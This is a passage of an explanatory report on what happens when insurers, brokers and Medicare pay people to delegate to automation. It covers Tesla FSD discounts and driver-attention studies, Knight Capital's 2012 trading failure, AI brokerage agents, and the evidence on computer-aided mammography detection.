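Her records make FSD look more than twice as safe, although it prevented nothing. An insurer that halved her price on that evidence would lose money once the discount persuaded her to use FSD in town. It isn't known how much of Tesla's reported advantage comes from the choice of roads. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, asked Tesla for its total mileage with FSD, with its older Autopilot system and with neither. NHTSA didn't ask for mileage by type of road, so Tesla's answer wouldn't settle the question.

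#### Who was driving when the car crashed

Drivers often take over just before a crash, which makes it hard to decide whether to attribute the crash to the driver or the system. If FSD heads for a parked lorry and the driver grabs the wheel one second before impact, the crash would be attributed to the driver in a count of crashes with FSD on at impact. In its investigation of FSD in poor visibility, NHTSA includes any crash in which the system was on at some point in the preceding 15 seconds, which is a quarter of a mile at 60 mph.

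A long window can err in the other direction and count a crash that the driver caused ten seconds after she switched FSD off for good. Tesla and its critics should at least report the rate under several windows. No window shows how often an attentive driver took over and no crash followed. Those takeovers make FSD's crash record look better, and they depend on attention that a discount might reduce.

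In June 2026, Democratic senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated Tesla's safety claims or requested the crash data behind them. They called the analysis "weak and misleading" and wanted a reply by July 7. NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter.

An insurer could avoid most of these problems by using its own claims data. Lemonade knows second by second whether FSD is on, so it could compare claims for the same cars, on the same roads and at the same times of day, with FSD on and off. The comparison would still cover only drivers who chose to use FSD.

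### Attention during a month of practice

The best evidence on attention comes from two studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In both, researchers gave volunteers a car for about a month and filmed them. Neither study involved FSD or a discount.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, followed three groups of drivers, 29 people in total, for a month in a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from traffic. All three groups did distracting things with their eyes and hands, such as texting or eating, more often with Pilot Assist than without it. In two groups, distraction also increased from the first half of the month to the second.

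IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that the third group was distracted throughout the study, for more than 30% of their time with Pilot Assist on. They had a newer version of the software, with updated attention reminders, but the researchers had also recruited them because they drove a lot on motorways. Either difference might explain the result, as might chance, since the group had only nine people. If frequent motorway drivers stop watching the road sooner because the system rarely fails there, a discount that attracts them will attract people who are already distracted.

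#### Learning to satisfy the sensor

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot. At the time, the car monitored attention only by detecting force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a silent message, then added sounds, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

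The volunteers drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First warnings per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Warnings that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Hands on the wheel when a warning began | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts (all drivers) | 9 | 1 |

The volunteers learned how long they could ignore the road before the car moved beyond a first warning. They responded to the first message faster, so fewer warnings escalated, but they also took their hands off the wheel more. In the seconds around a first warning, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month. Some people used a knee to silence the warning. IIHS president David Harkey said drivers had learned that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

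Tesla's Safety Score counts inattention only when it leads to a lockout, which happened after just 16 of the 3,858 warnings (0.4%). Lockouts declined steadily during the month, so a reward based on them alone would have paid the volunteers more over time, even though the film showed them taking their hands off the wheel more.

The study has clear limits. Twelve of the 14 volunteers were men, and one person caused 12 of the 16 lockouts. Warnings are a crude sign of inattention, because in about half of the first warnings the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it. Newer Teslas can also monitor the driver with a camera, so holding the wheel with a knee is less likely to fool the system. Mueller and colleagues didn't measure crashes. Several short glances away may be safer than one long one, so the shorter warnings could be partly beneficial.

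The volunteers got $80 for an interview and nothing for using Autopilot. Their attention slipped anyway, so a similar decline among Lemonade's customers wouldn't prove that the discount caused it.

#### More automated miles, more distracted miles

A discount could increase distraction even if drivers behaved no differently with the system on. Suppose a driver is distracted for 10% of the miles she drives by hand and 30% of her automated miles, which is close to the third Volvo group's rate. If a discount leads her to automate 800 miles out of every 1,000 instead of 500, her distracted miles rise from 200 to 260. If the discount also made her slightly less careful, raising her distraction rate to 35% of automated miles, the total would be 300.

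The first 60 extra miles would come from drivers using the system more, and the next 40 from drivers watching it less. Both matter to other road users, but they need different remedies. Better driver monitoring would reduce distraction regardless of the insurer's discount, while changing the discount would reverse only the effects it had caused.

### Two crashes with nobody braking

Unlike the systems in those studies, Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways while a camera tracks their eyes. In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious US transport accidents, published its findings on two crashes in which hands-free BlueCruise was on. In each, a Ford hit a stationary car at more than 70 mph at night, and neither the driver nor the car braked.

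NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) attributes the first crash, in San Antonio, to a driver who was probably looking at the navigation screen and relied too much on Ford's BlueCruise system. The crash killed the driver of a stationary car. The second crash, in Philadelphia, killed two people. The driver using BlueCruise had been drinking, was probably using her phone, and was travelling 27 mph over the limit through roadworks. NTSB concluded that overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it also contributed to this crash, but she might have crashed in a car without it.

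Drivers had to watch the road because, above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control is designed not to slow down for objects that have never moved. Its sensors too easily mistake a bridge or a sign for a parked car. The owner's manual didn't specifically mention this, so drivers were responsible for a hazard they had no particular reason to know the system would miss. In both cases, the car in front had just swerved out of the way.

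The camera didn't make up for this, because it issued a warning only after a driver had looked away for five seconds straight, and a brief glance at the road reset the clock. A driver who looked down for four seconds and up for one could spend 80% of a journey looking down without getting a warning. At 75 mph, the car would travel 440 feet during each look down. The camera also couldn't distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held up in front of it. The NTSB wants Ford to add up short glances away from the road over a longer period, and wants NHTSA to require better monitoring in all new cars with partial automation.

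Two crashes can't show how often drivers rely too much on BlueCruise, or whether it causes more crashes than it prevents. But they do show how an insurer could overlook this overreliance. Both drivers may have had weeks of uneventful automated miles before they crashed, and a discount that counted those miles would have rewarded both drivers.

### Sleeping drivers and federal investigations

NBC News found 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla, 17 of them from 2026, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). This evidence is anecdotal, since some videos may be staged and nobody knows how many drivers fall asleep without being filmed, but it suggests that people can defeat Tesla's monitoring. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the government about the videos in September and asked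 whether NHTSA had tested what happens when drivers wear sunglasses or cover the camera.

Tesla has sent drivers mixed messages. It says they must pay full attention, but when someone asked on X whether he could text while using FSD, Elon Musk, its chief executive, replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain this and 14 other statements and videos. In one of the videos, which Musk shared, a driver makes an espresso, leans his seat back out of reach of the steering wheel and says he might take a nap. A driver who sees such posts, and then gets a discount for each automated mile, has some reason to think that close supervision is optional.

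NHTSA had several investigations of Tesla's driver assistance under way in 2026:

| Subject | Opened | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| FSD in glare, fog and dust | October 2024, upgraded March 2026 | 3.2 million vehicles, nine crashes, one death |
| Traffic violations with FSD on | October 2025 | 2.9 million vehicles, 58 incidents by March 2026 |
| How Tesla reports crashes | Before March 2026 | – |
| A Model 3 that hit a house and killed a resident | June 2026 | One crash |

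The first investigation is the furthest along. It has been upgraded to an "engineering analysis", which typically comes before a possible recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Electrek reported in March that NHTSA was examining six more incidents that might be related. The second investigation covers cars that ran red lights or crossed into oncoming lanes, and began with NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). The last concerns a crash whose driver told police he had been using an automated driving system, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026).

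The visibility investigation matters most for paid delegation, because a driver can correct a failure only if she notices it. An FSD mile in fog earns the same perfect score as one in sunshine. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, NHTSA found that FSD either missed the poor conditions or warned drivers only immediately before the crash. The agency has asked Tesla why it changed the warning from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. It has also asked Tesla to list every activity it considers acceptable while FSD is on. Tesla's reply was due in August.

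*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes more recent federal crash records, which Tesla or the government had partly blacked out. Nobody can calculate a crash rate from such records without knowing which system was on, how far people drove with it and what the driver was doing.

### How to measure what the discount does

We still lack a comparison between similar FSD users who do and don't get cheaper automated miles. The staggered introduction of the discounts may already have made one possible. Lemonade gives existing customers the discount automatically when their policy renews, so someone whose policy renewed in February would have got it months before a neighbour whose policy renewed in July, for reasons unrelated to how either drives. Both would have received the same software updates in the meantime. Lemonade or Tesla could compare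 how much such drivers used FSD, on which roads, and how often the car had to warn them.

A simpler test is possible with Tesla's discount, which reaches its maximum of 10% when drivers automate 50% of their miles. If drivers respond to the discount, an unusually large number should end the month just above 50%. That would show that the discount changes how much driving people delegate, but it would not show whether they keep watching the road.

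A randomised trial would be more convincing. An insurer could randomly assign willing FSD subscribers to receive no reward, a fixed rebate, or a discount on each automated mile worth the same on average as the rebate. Comparing the last two groups would separate the effect of paying for automation from the effect of a lower bill. The researchers should measure the number of automated miles, how long drivers look away on the same types of road, and how quickly they respond when they need to intervene.

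Crashes are too rare to be the main outcome of a small trial. A driver with a Safety Score of 90, the score Tesla assumes for new customers, has about 0.5 predicted collisions per million miles, or 0.006 in a year of 12,000 miles. A trial would need roughly 47,000 drivers in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting a 25% increase in collisions. Minor insurance claims are more common and would require fewer drivers. Measuring attention would require far fewer, since Mueller and colleagues recorded thousands of warnings from 14 drivers in a month.

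A fourth group could earn the discount only on miles when the camera shows them watching the road. If these drivers watched the road more closely than the other groups and used FSD just as much, an insurer could keep the discount and remove much of the danger. But drivers would also learn what the camera detects, as Autopilot's drivers learned to nudge the wheel. The researchers would therefore have to judge attention from separate video of the driver rather than from the signal that triggers the discount.

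## Do traders who bear their own losses delegate more carefully?

Someone who lets a program trade her savings mostly risks her own money, whereas a driver who stops watching the road endangers strangers, and an insurer pays for much of the damage. Because the trader bears nearly all the loss from an error, the decision rule implies that she should delegate about the right amount, provided she knows how good the program is.

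Evidence from trading suggests that people often don't know whether delegating a decision will improve it, and that some will pay to avoid deciding even when delegating can't help. Very little of this evidence involves a reward for delegating, so most of it shows how people use automation when they bear their own losses.

### What brokers reward

Brokers can reward automation by charging less for orders that a program places, and exchanges can pay rebates to firms whose programs keep quoting prices. Apps for small investors have little room to cut commissions. Robinhood already charges none on shares, according to The Information, and neither does its rival Public, according to NerdWallet's *Public.com 2026 Review*.

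Brokers' bonuses mostly reward customers for switching firms. Robinhood's *HOOD Rewards Account Transfer Bonus* offers 1% on assets that customers move from another broker, or 2% if they subscribe to its Gold plan. In November 2025, Robinhood also offered bonuses for moving money into accounts that it manages, which comes closer to paying for delegation. But transfers between a customer's own Robinhood accounts didn't count, so someone who already picked her own shares at Robinhood couldn't earn the bonus by letting it manage that money instead.

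Public has even charged extra for delegation. In November 2025 it began letting customers describe a portfolio and have AI build it for a 0.49% fee, according to Axios' *Public launches AI-powered brokerage* (2025). If Public charges the fee yearly, as funds usually do, a customer pays $49 a year on a $10,000 portfolio that she could build herself without the fee.

Commission-free trading can still encourage heavy use of an agent, because much of its cost is hidden. Suppose an agent buys and sells everything in a $3,500 account once every trading day, and the gap between buying and selling prices costs 0.05% each time. Over 252 trading days, that comes to 12.6% of the account, or about $440. Robinhood earns money from the trading firms that execute its customers' orders, so it gains when an agent trades often.

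Two other changes favour frequent trading. Public pays customers to trade options, and an agent can place many more of those trades than a person. In June 2026, according to the Miami Herald, the US also ended a rule that had locked some customers out when they reached four trades in five days.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital Americas, a US broker, accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. On August 1, 2012, its software sent millions of orders that no customer had asked for, and Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, reconstructed what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order settling its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

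The New York Stock Exchange was about to start a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part. The code was for Knight's router, the program that splits an order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. It was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight no longer used but had never deleted.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using Power Peg but leaves it on its servers |
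| 2005 | Knight moves the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and doesn't retest Power Peg |
| July 3, 2012 | The SEC approves the exchange's new programme |
| From July 27 | Knight installs the new code in stages, but a technician misses one of eight servers |
| August 1, 8:01 a.m. | Knight's system starts emailing staff about an error |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens and the unwanted trading begins |
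| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stops sending the orders |

Knight had reused an old switch to turn on the new code. The switch worked on seven servers, but on the eighth it started Power Peg. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the router should have stopped after buying 1,000, but without its counter, Power Peg kept trading. Knight traded 397 million shares to fill 212 small orders, or about 1.9 million shares per order.

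Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

#### A cheap check and an expensive failure

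No second technician reviewed the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required such a review. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the failure. An hour-long review that cost $100 would be worth doing if it lowered the chance of a $460 million loss by more than one in 4.6 million.

A firm may not know in advance which of thousands of possible checks will matter, but it could make 10,000 such reviews a year for $1 million. That would be worth paying to prevent one loss of this size every 460 years.

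So Knight had plenty of reason to be careful, and its own money was at stake, but it seems to have misjudged the risk. When its staff assessed the firm's controls in 2011, they didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. The firm fixed that system but didn't check broadly whether its other systems could send bad orders.

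#### Did the prospect of revenue matter?

Knight had a commercial reason to be ready on the first day, because customers who wanted to use the new programme could have gone to another broker. Its deadline was the exchange's start date, four weeks after the SEC's approval.

But the SEC's order doesn't state how much revenue Knight expected, how it paid its staff, or whether anyone suggested waiting. Some of the facts also fit poorly with a last-minute rush. Knight installed the code over several days, a few servers at a time, and it had left Power Peg in place for nine years. The case is therefore good evidence that a firm can supervise automation badly even when it bears the loss, but it only weakly supports the idea that expected revenue was the cause.

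#### Rules that already applied

Knight was also breaking a rule written to prevent this kind of failure. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block:

- orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates;
- orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit.

A broker must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. The full rule had been in force for eight months when Knight's router failed.

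Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but nothing stopped the orders when the account passed it. By the end, Knight held $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back. If those positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second. Senior staff could see them growing, but the monitoring program didn't display the limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

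Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). That was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost from the failure, so the threat of such a penalty gives brokers little extra reason to be careful. The rule is useful mainly because it makes firms install controls against failures they might not otherwise imagine.

Whether it has prevented similar failures since then is hard to judge, because enforcement cases show where controls failed but not which orders working controls blocked. Regulators could learn more by collecting brokers' records of blocked orders and estimating what each would have cost.

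### Paying a stranger to choose heads or tails

Individual investors also delegate for reasons largely unrelated to getting better results. In *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2026) asked 789 people in the UK to choose between lotteries for real money. For some choices, participants could pay to copy the choice of one of five earlier participants. Because they were copying other people, the experiment addresses why investors delegate but not what they think of AI.

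Each lottery depended on a coin toss. In the trivial task, participants chose between two lotteries that were identical except that heads and tails were swapped, so skill could not help. The simple task offered six lotteries, two of which were clearly worse than another of the six. In the complex task, participants divided their money among six lotteries.

The fee was either 10p or £1. Participants had a one-in-three chance of paying it, because it applied only if the computer picked that part of the experiment for payment, so delegating cost 3p or 33p on average. The table shows the share who delegated in the first experiment, for two of the three versions that Freer and colleagues tested.

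| Task | Past earnings hidden, 10p fee | Past earnings hidden, £1 fee | Quality ratings hidden, 10p fee | Quality ratings hidden, £1 fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 54.1% | 43.9% | 50.5% | 54.5% |
| Simple | 60.2% | 40.8% | 50.5% | 51.5% |
| Complex | 71.4% | 60.2% | 63.9% | 65.7% |

About half the participants were willing to pay someone else to choose between heads and tails. Freer and colleagues attribute this to blame shifting, which they define broadly as including any wish to avoid a decision. Participants delegated more often when the task was complex, but not when it involved a choice about risk, which is evidence against the idea that investors delegate because it makes risk easier to accept.

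Freer and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether people delegated just to finish sooner. The 200 participants had to complete each task before they could delegate it, so delegating saved no work. The share who delegated fell by about seven percentage points, a drop of borderline statistical significance. Saving time therefore explains at most a small part of the result.

Delegating rarely gained participants more than the fee. In the complex task with the £1 fee, the least efficient participant gave up only 39p by choosing badly, yet 60% of those who weren't shown past earnings were willing to pay the £1 to delegate. In money terms that is clearly over-delegation, and the participants bore the whole cost. But the cost-based definition also counts effort, and some people may dislike deciding enough to pay £1 to avoid it. The stakes were also small, with average winnings of about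 £4.50, and people may be more careful with their savings.

#### What the fee changed

The experiment isolates the effect of a fee on delegation, which most studies of investors can't do. When past earnings were hidden, raising the fee from 10p to £1 cut delegation by about 14 percentage points on average across the three tasks. Under the decision rule, paying people to delegate should increase delegation, although Freer and colleagues didn't test this.

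When participants could see what the earlier investors had earned but not how well those investors had chosen, the higher fee made no clear difference. The earnings ranged from £2.50 to £8.50, mostly because of luck. Freer and colleagues suggest that even a £1 fee looked minor compared with such a wide range. Something similar could happen if a trading app displays an agent's recent profits next to a small fee.

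### Copying the winners

Past earnings also influenced whom people copied. More than 90% of those who delegated without seeing quality ratings chose one of the two highest earners, who had made worse decisions but had been lucky. When participants saw both earnings and ratings, about half still chose one of those two. When they saw only ratings, more than 90% chose someone with a high rating.

This habit can increase risk as well as waste money on fees. Freer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2020) in which people could copy other investors, as on a copy-trading platform. About 35% of them delegated. The most successful investors had usually taken large risks and been lucky, so copying them could substantially increase the risk people took.

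Suppose 40 cautious investors each gain 2% in a month, while another 40 gamble, with an even chance of gaining or losing 20%. The gamblers make nothing on average, but about 20 of them will gain 20% and fill the top places in the rankings, so anyone who copies a leader ends up gambling.

Investors may be more willing to hand money to an algorithm than to a person. Freer and colleagues also cite a study by Holzmeister and colleagues in which Swedish investors delegated most often to an algorithm. As in the research on algorithm appreciation, they hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes.

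### AI agents with brokerage accounts

In May 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to trade shares (Robinhood, 2026). It later added options and cryptocurrency, and brokers such as Webull and eToro offer related services, according to Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading*. A Robinhood agent trades from a separate account and can use only the money the customer deposits there. Robinhood's announcement offers no reward for letting an agent place trades, so figures on how much customers use agents don't measure the effect of paying them to delegate.

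Robinhood customers have so far entrusted little money to AI agents. By early July, its 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts. The Information reported that many users were experimenting or using agents for research. By late October the accounts held over $250 million, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform. If there are still at least 70,000 accounts, the average balance is around $3,600 or less.

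We would expect small deposits from people who know they will bear the losses, but also from users of any new product in its first few months. Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said that use was accelerating. The test will be whether customers remain careful after a long run of uneventful trades.

#### Who approves the trades, and who pays for mistakes

Brokers supervise these agents in different ways. When Robinhood launched the service, agents could trade without the customer approving each order. By October it had also built agents into its app, and trade approvals are on by default for those agents, according to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*. The same page advertises an upcoming feature that lets agents trade continuously, which would be hard to combine with approving every trade. Approvals may add little checking anyway if customers accept nearly all of them, as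 users of Claude Code did.

Public gives its agents less discretion. A customer describes a task in ordinary language, such as buying a share whenever its price falls by 5%, and the agent carries it out "exactly as defined", according to FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios*. The customer checks the instructions once, on a confirmation screen. Public doesn't warn her before each trade, and nobody can reverse a completed trade. If the agent misinterpreted her instructions and she missed the error on the screen, it will repeat the mistake until she notices.

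Robinhood and Public both leave the losses with the customer. Robinhood says it isn't responsible for losses from an agent's decisions. Public's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement* excludes many kinds of claim. As far as the law allows, it caps the rest at what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months, so a customer who paid no fees might not recover anything.

These terms give customers a strong reason to choose and watch their agents carefully, but they give the broker little reason to warn customers about a bad agent. A broker that earns money on each order can profit from an agent that trades a lot and loses money, at least until the customer leaves. By contrast, an insurer like Lemonade loses money if the system it rewards customers for using causes crashes.

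#### Too early to know whether they make money

There seems to be no published study of these agents' returns. In July, The Information wrote that it was too early for even the firms involved to judge how well the agents traded.

Some customers are running their own tests, comparing an agent's results with their own or with those of other agents. These tests are much less informative than they look. Suppose an agent's true average return is five percentage points a year higher than its owner's, and the gap between their returns has a standard deviation of 20 points a year. After three months, the agent has only a 55% chance of being ahead. The average gap would take about 64 years to reach twice its standard error, the usual threshold for ruling out chance.

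A trial of 50 tasks can reveal a lot when each answer is clearly right or wrong, as in the earlier examples. Trading results are harder to judge because a bad decision can make money and a good one can lose it. Customers who pick the agent with the best recent results may repeat the mistake of the people who copied lucky investors. They would learn more by checking whether the agent followed instructions, how much risk it took and how much it lost to trading costs.

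### When failures are rare and large

An AI trading bot once sent someone $250,000 instead of a small tip, according to Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026). Most people will never see a failure like this, so they can't easily learn from experience how to avoid one.

Suppose an agent saves its owner $5 worth of effort every trading day. The table compares two agents that both lose her an average of $10 a day through errors, so she shouldn't use either.

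| Agent's errors | Average loss per day | Chance of no error in a month | Chance of no error in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100, on one day in ten | $10 | 11% | Almost zero |
| $10,000, on one day in a thousand | $10 | 98% | 78% |

A trader who bears her own losses has a reason to care about the odds of an error, but she doesn't necessarily know them. She will probably discover the first agent's problem within weeks and stop using it. The second agent has a 78% chance of making no errors for a year, and she may take an error-free year as proof that it is safe.

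Traders who underestimate how much they could lose respond more strongly to a payment for delegating. If a trader knows that $10,000 is at stake, a $5 payment lowers the accuracy she requires of the system by only 0.05 percentage points. A trader who has never seen a large loss may act as if only $100 were at stake, and the same payment then lowers her requirement by five percentage points. Rewards for delegation are therefore most dangerous when a system has worked well for a long time but could still fail badly.

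People also can't lose more than they have. If the owner of the second agent has only $4,000, an error that costs $10,000 leaves someone else to cover $6,000. Her own average loss is then $4 a day, which is less than the $5 she saves, so she would use the agent even if she knew the odds exactly. A company's owners have the same protection if it fails with debts it can't pay. Knight's software failure left it short of the capital regulators require, though it survived long enough to merge with another firm.

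#### Losses to other traders

Knight's orders also affected people outside the firm. In 75 stocks, its trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of those stocks, they made up more than half of the volume, and prices moved by over 10%. The SEC found that some traders got worse prices as a result and others got better ones.

If Knight pushed a $10 share up to $11, a pension fund that bought at that price paid $1 too much, but the seller received $1 extra. Knight's own loss was likewise mostly a gain for the people who traded against it. Much of the harm to some people in a market is a gain to others, unlike in a car crash, where nobody receives what the victim loses. Knight's stake may therefore have been larger than the total harm, yet it still took too little care. Losses to others matter more if a broker collapses and can't pay its customers,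 or if investors stop trusting prices.

Robinhood's agents manage too little money to do anything comparable. Their accounts hold a total of less than 4% of the value of the positions that Knight built up by accident. That could change if deposits keep growing and many customers use similar models, because the models might sell the same shares at the same time and each customer would consider only her own losses.

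An automatic limit on losses works even when a trader has misjudged the odds. Robinhood's separate accounts limit losses on ordinary share purchases, because an agent that goes wrong can't spend more than the customer deposited. But Robinhood warns that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment, so the deposit may not cap the loss if agents use them. Knight's $2 million limit could also have capped its losses if it had stopped the router.

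## Does paying clinics to use decision support improve care?

A clinic that earns a fee for running diagnostic software keeps the fee whether or not the software helps, while patients bear most of the harm from errors. Medicare, the US public insurer mainly for people aged 65 and over, paid clinics extra for each mammogram (breast X-ray) they analyzed with such software. Most clinics adopted the software, and a very large study later found no benefit to patients.

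### A fee that came before the evidence

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software searches a mammogram and marks suspicious areas. A radiologist reads the image, looks at the marks and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. The radiologist delegates only part of the search and is still supposed to check the whole image. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first CAD program in 1998, after promising studies on selected test images.

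Congress passed a law in December 2000 that made Medicare pay for computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography. Medicare paid $15 a mammogram for CAD from April 2001 and switched to its ordinary fee schedule in 2002, according to Chaikind, Tilson and colleagues (2001) in *Medicare Provisions in the Medicare, Medicaid, and SCHIP Benefits Improvement and Protection*. Only one CAD product had FDA approval for breast imaging at the time, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie in *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography*.

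The American College of Radiology opposed the provision for higher digital mammography payments, although its members would have collected some of the money. It said nobody had proved that the technology found more cancers, and warned against letting "corporate interests, rather than scientific study" decide. The Susan G. Komen foundation, a patient group, supported the higher payments, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Digital mammography payments bill splits vendors and ACR*. The head of one equipment maker said that his company and GE did too.

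| Year | Medicare's extra payment for CAD | Share of screening mammograms read with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $15, from April | Under 5% |
| 2002 | $17.74 | – |
| 2003 | $19.13, from March | – |
| 2004 | – | 39% (Medicare) |
| 2008 | – | 74% (Medicare) |
| 2015 | About $7 | – |
| 2017 | No separate payment | – |

The figures for 2002 and 2003 come from AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003). The article gives the 2002 total as $17.14, but the two parts it lists add up to $17.74, which also fits the 7.8% rise it reports.

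In 2003, $15.82 of the fee covered equipment and staff and only $3.31 covered the radiologist's reading, so the owner of the CAD system had the most to gain. An owner who paid $100,000 for a system would recover the price after about 6,300 Medicare mammograms, and most of the later payments would be profit. The radiologist, who had to look at all the marks, earned much less from the fee unless she also owned the clinic.

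### Did the fee cause the adoption?

The timing suggests that paying for computer-aided detection (CAD) increased its use. Between 2004 and 2008, the number of Medicare screening mammograms rose by 2%, but the number read with CAD rose by 91%, according to *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010). *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* credits the payment with dramatically increasing adoption.

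The timing of early adoption also fits this account. Joshua Fenton, of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues studied 43 mammography facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002. Seven of them began using CAD, and none used it for more than 25 months. If those months were counted to the end of 2002, none of the seven started before about December 2000, when Congress approved the fee. But seven facilities are far too few to settle the question.

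Medicare introduced the payment everywhere at once, so there was no group of unpaid clinics for comparison. During the same years, clinics were also replacing film with digital machines, which made CAD much easier to use because staff no longer had to scan each film. The widely quoted rise in CAD use from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012 counts only mammograms that were both digital and read with CAD, so it partly measures the spread of digital machines.

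Clinics had reasons besides the fee to buy CAD. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, a review of research on adoption, lists better detection and time saved on second readings as well as profit. In 2008, private offices used CAD for 81% of Medicare screening mammograms, compared with 70% in hospitals. The gap is consistent with office owners caring more about the fee, but it is small, and offices may have differed from hospitals in other ways.

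Few clinics used the software in the three years after its approval, so the fee probably sped up adoption, but nobody can say by how much. A better test would compare clinics whose private insurers began paying at different times.

### What patients got for the money

*Study raises new doubts about value of breast CAD* (Yee, 2015) describes the large evaluation led by Constance Lehman of Massachusetts General Hospital. Her team examined 625,625 digital screening mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009, about 496,000 of them with CAD. They then used cancer registries to identify which women were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year.

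| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that radiologists caught) | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom they correctly cleared) | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ found per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) consists of abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond a milk duct. Some cases would never cause harm, so finding more of them isn't clearly a benefit.

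The 107 radiologists who sometimes used CAD caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. After adjustment for differences between the women, the odds of catching a cancer with CAD were about half the odds without it (odds ratio 0.53, margin of error 0.29 to 0.97). About five in every 1,000 women had cancer, so the gap of 6.3 percentage points means roughly one extra missed cancer per 3,100 mammograms.

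#### How far to trust the comparison

The study did not assign CAD at random. The 107 radiologists worked at some facilities that had it and others that didn't, so the women and the equipment differed. Half of the radiologists used CAD for at least 93% of their mammograms, which left only about 46,000 readings without it. At the study's overall cancer rate, those readings would include about 230 cancers, and the upper end of the margin of error is close to no difference. Lehman's team advised caution about this result.

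The result for all 271 radiologists is more reliable, but it also has weaknesses. About 73% of the mammograms read with CAD came from women who had had one a year earlier, compared with 57% of those read without it. Cancers that appear within a year of a clear mammogram may be harder to see. The researchers adjusted for the time since the last mammogram, age and breast density, but couldn't adjust for other factors, such as each radiologist's experience. The study is good evidence that CAD did not bring a large improvement, and weaker evidence that it made readings worse.

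It also measured the effect of using CAD, not of the payment. But if CAD did not help patients, any money spent on use that the fee caused was wasted.

#### Why the marks didn't help

CAD marks far more healthy tissue than cancer. Lehman's team considered an optimistic case in which it helps radiologists find one extra cancer per 1,000 women. It would also make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks among those women, and a radiologist who has to dismiss two to four false marks per woman may also dismiss the mark on a real cancer.

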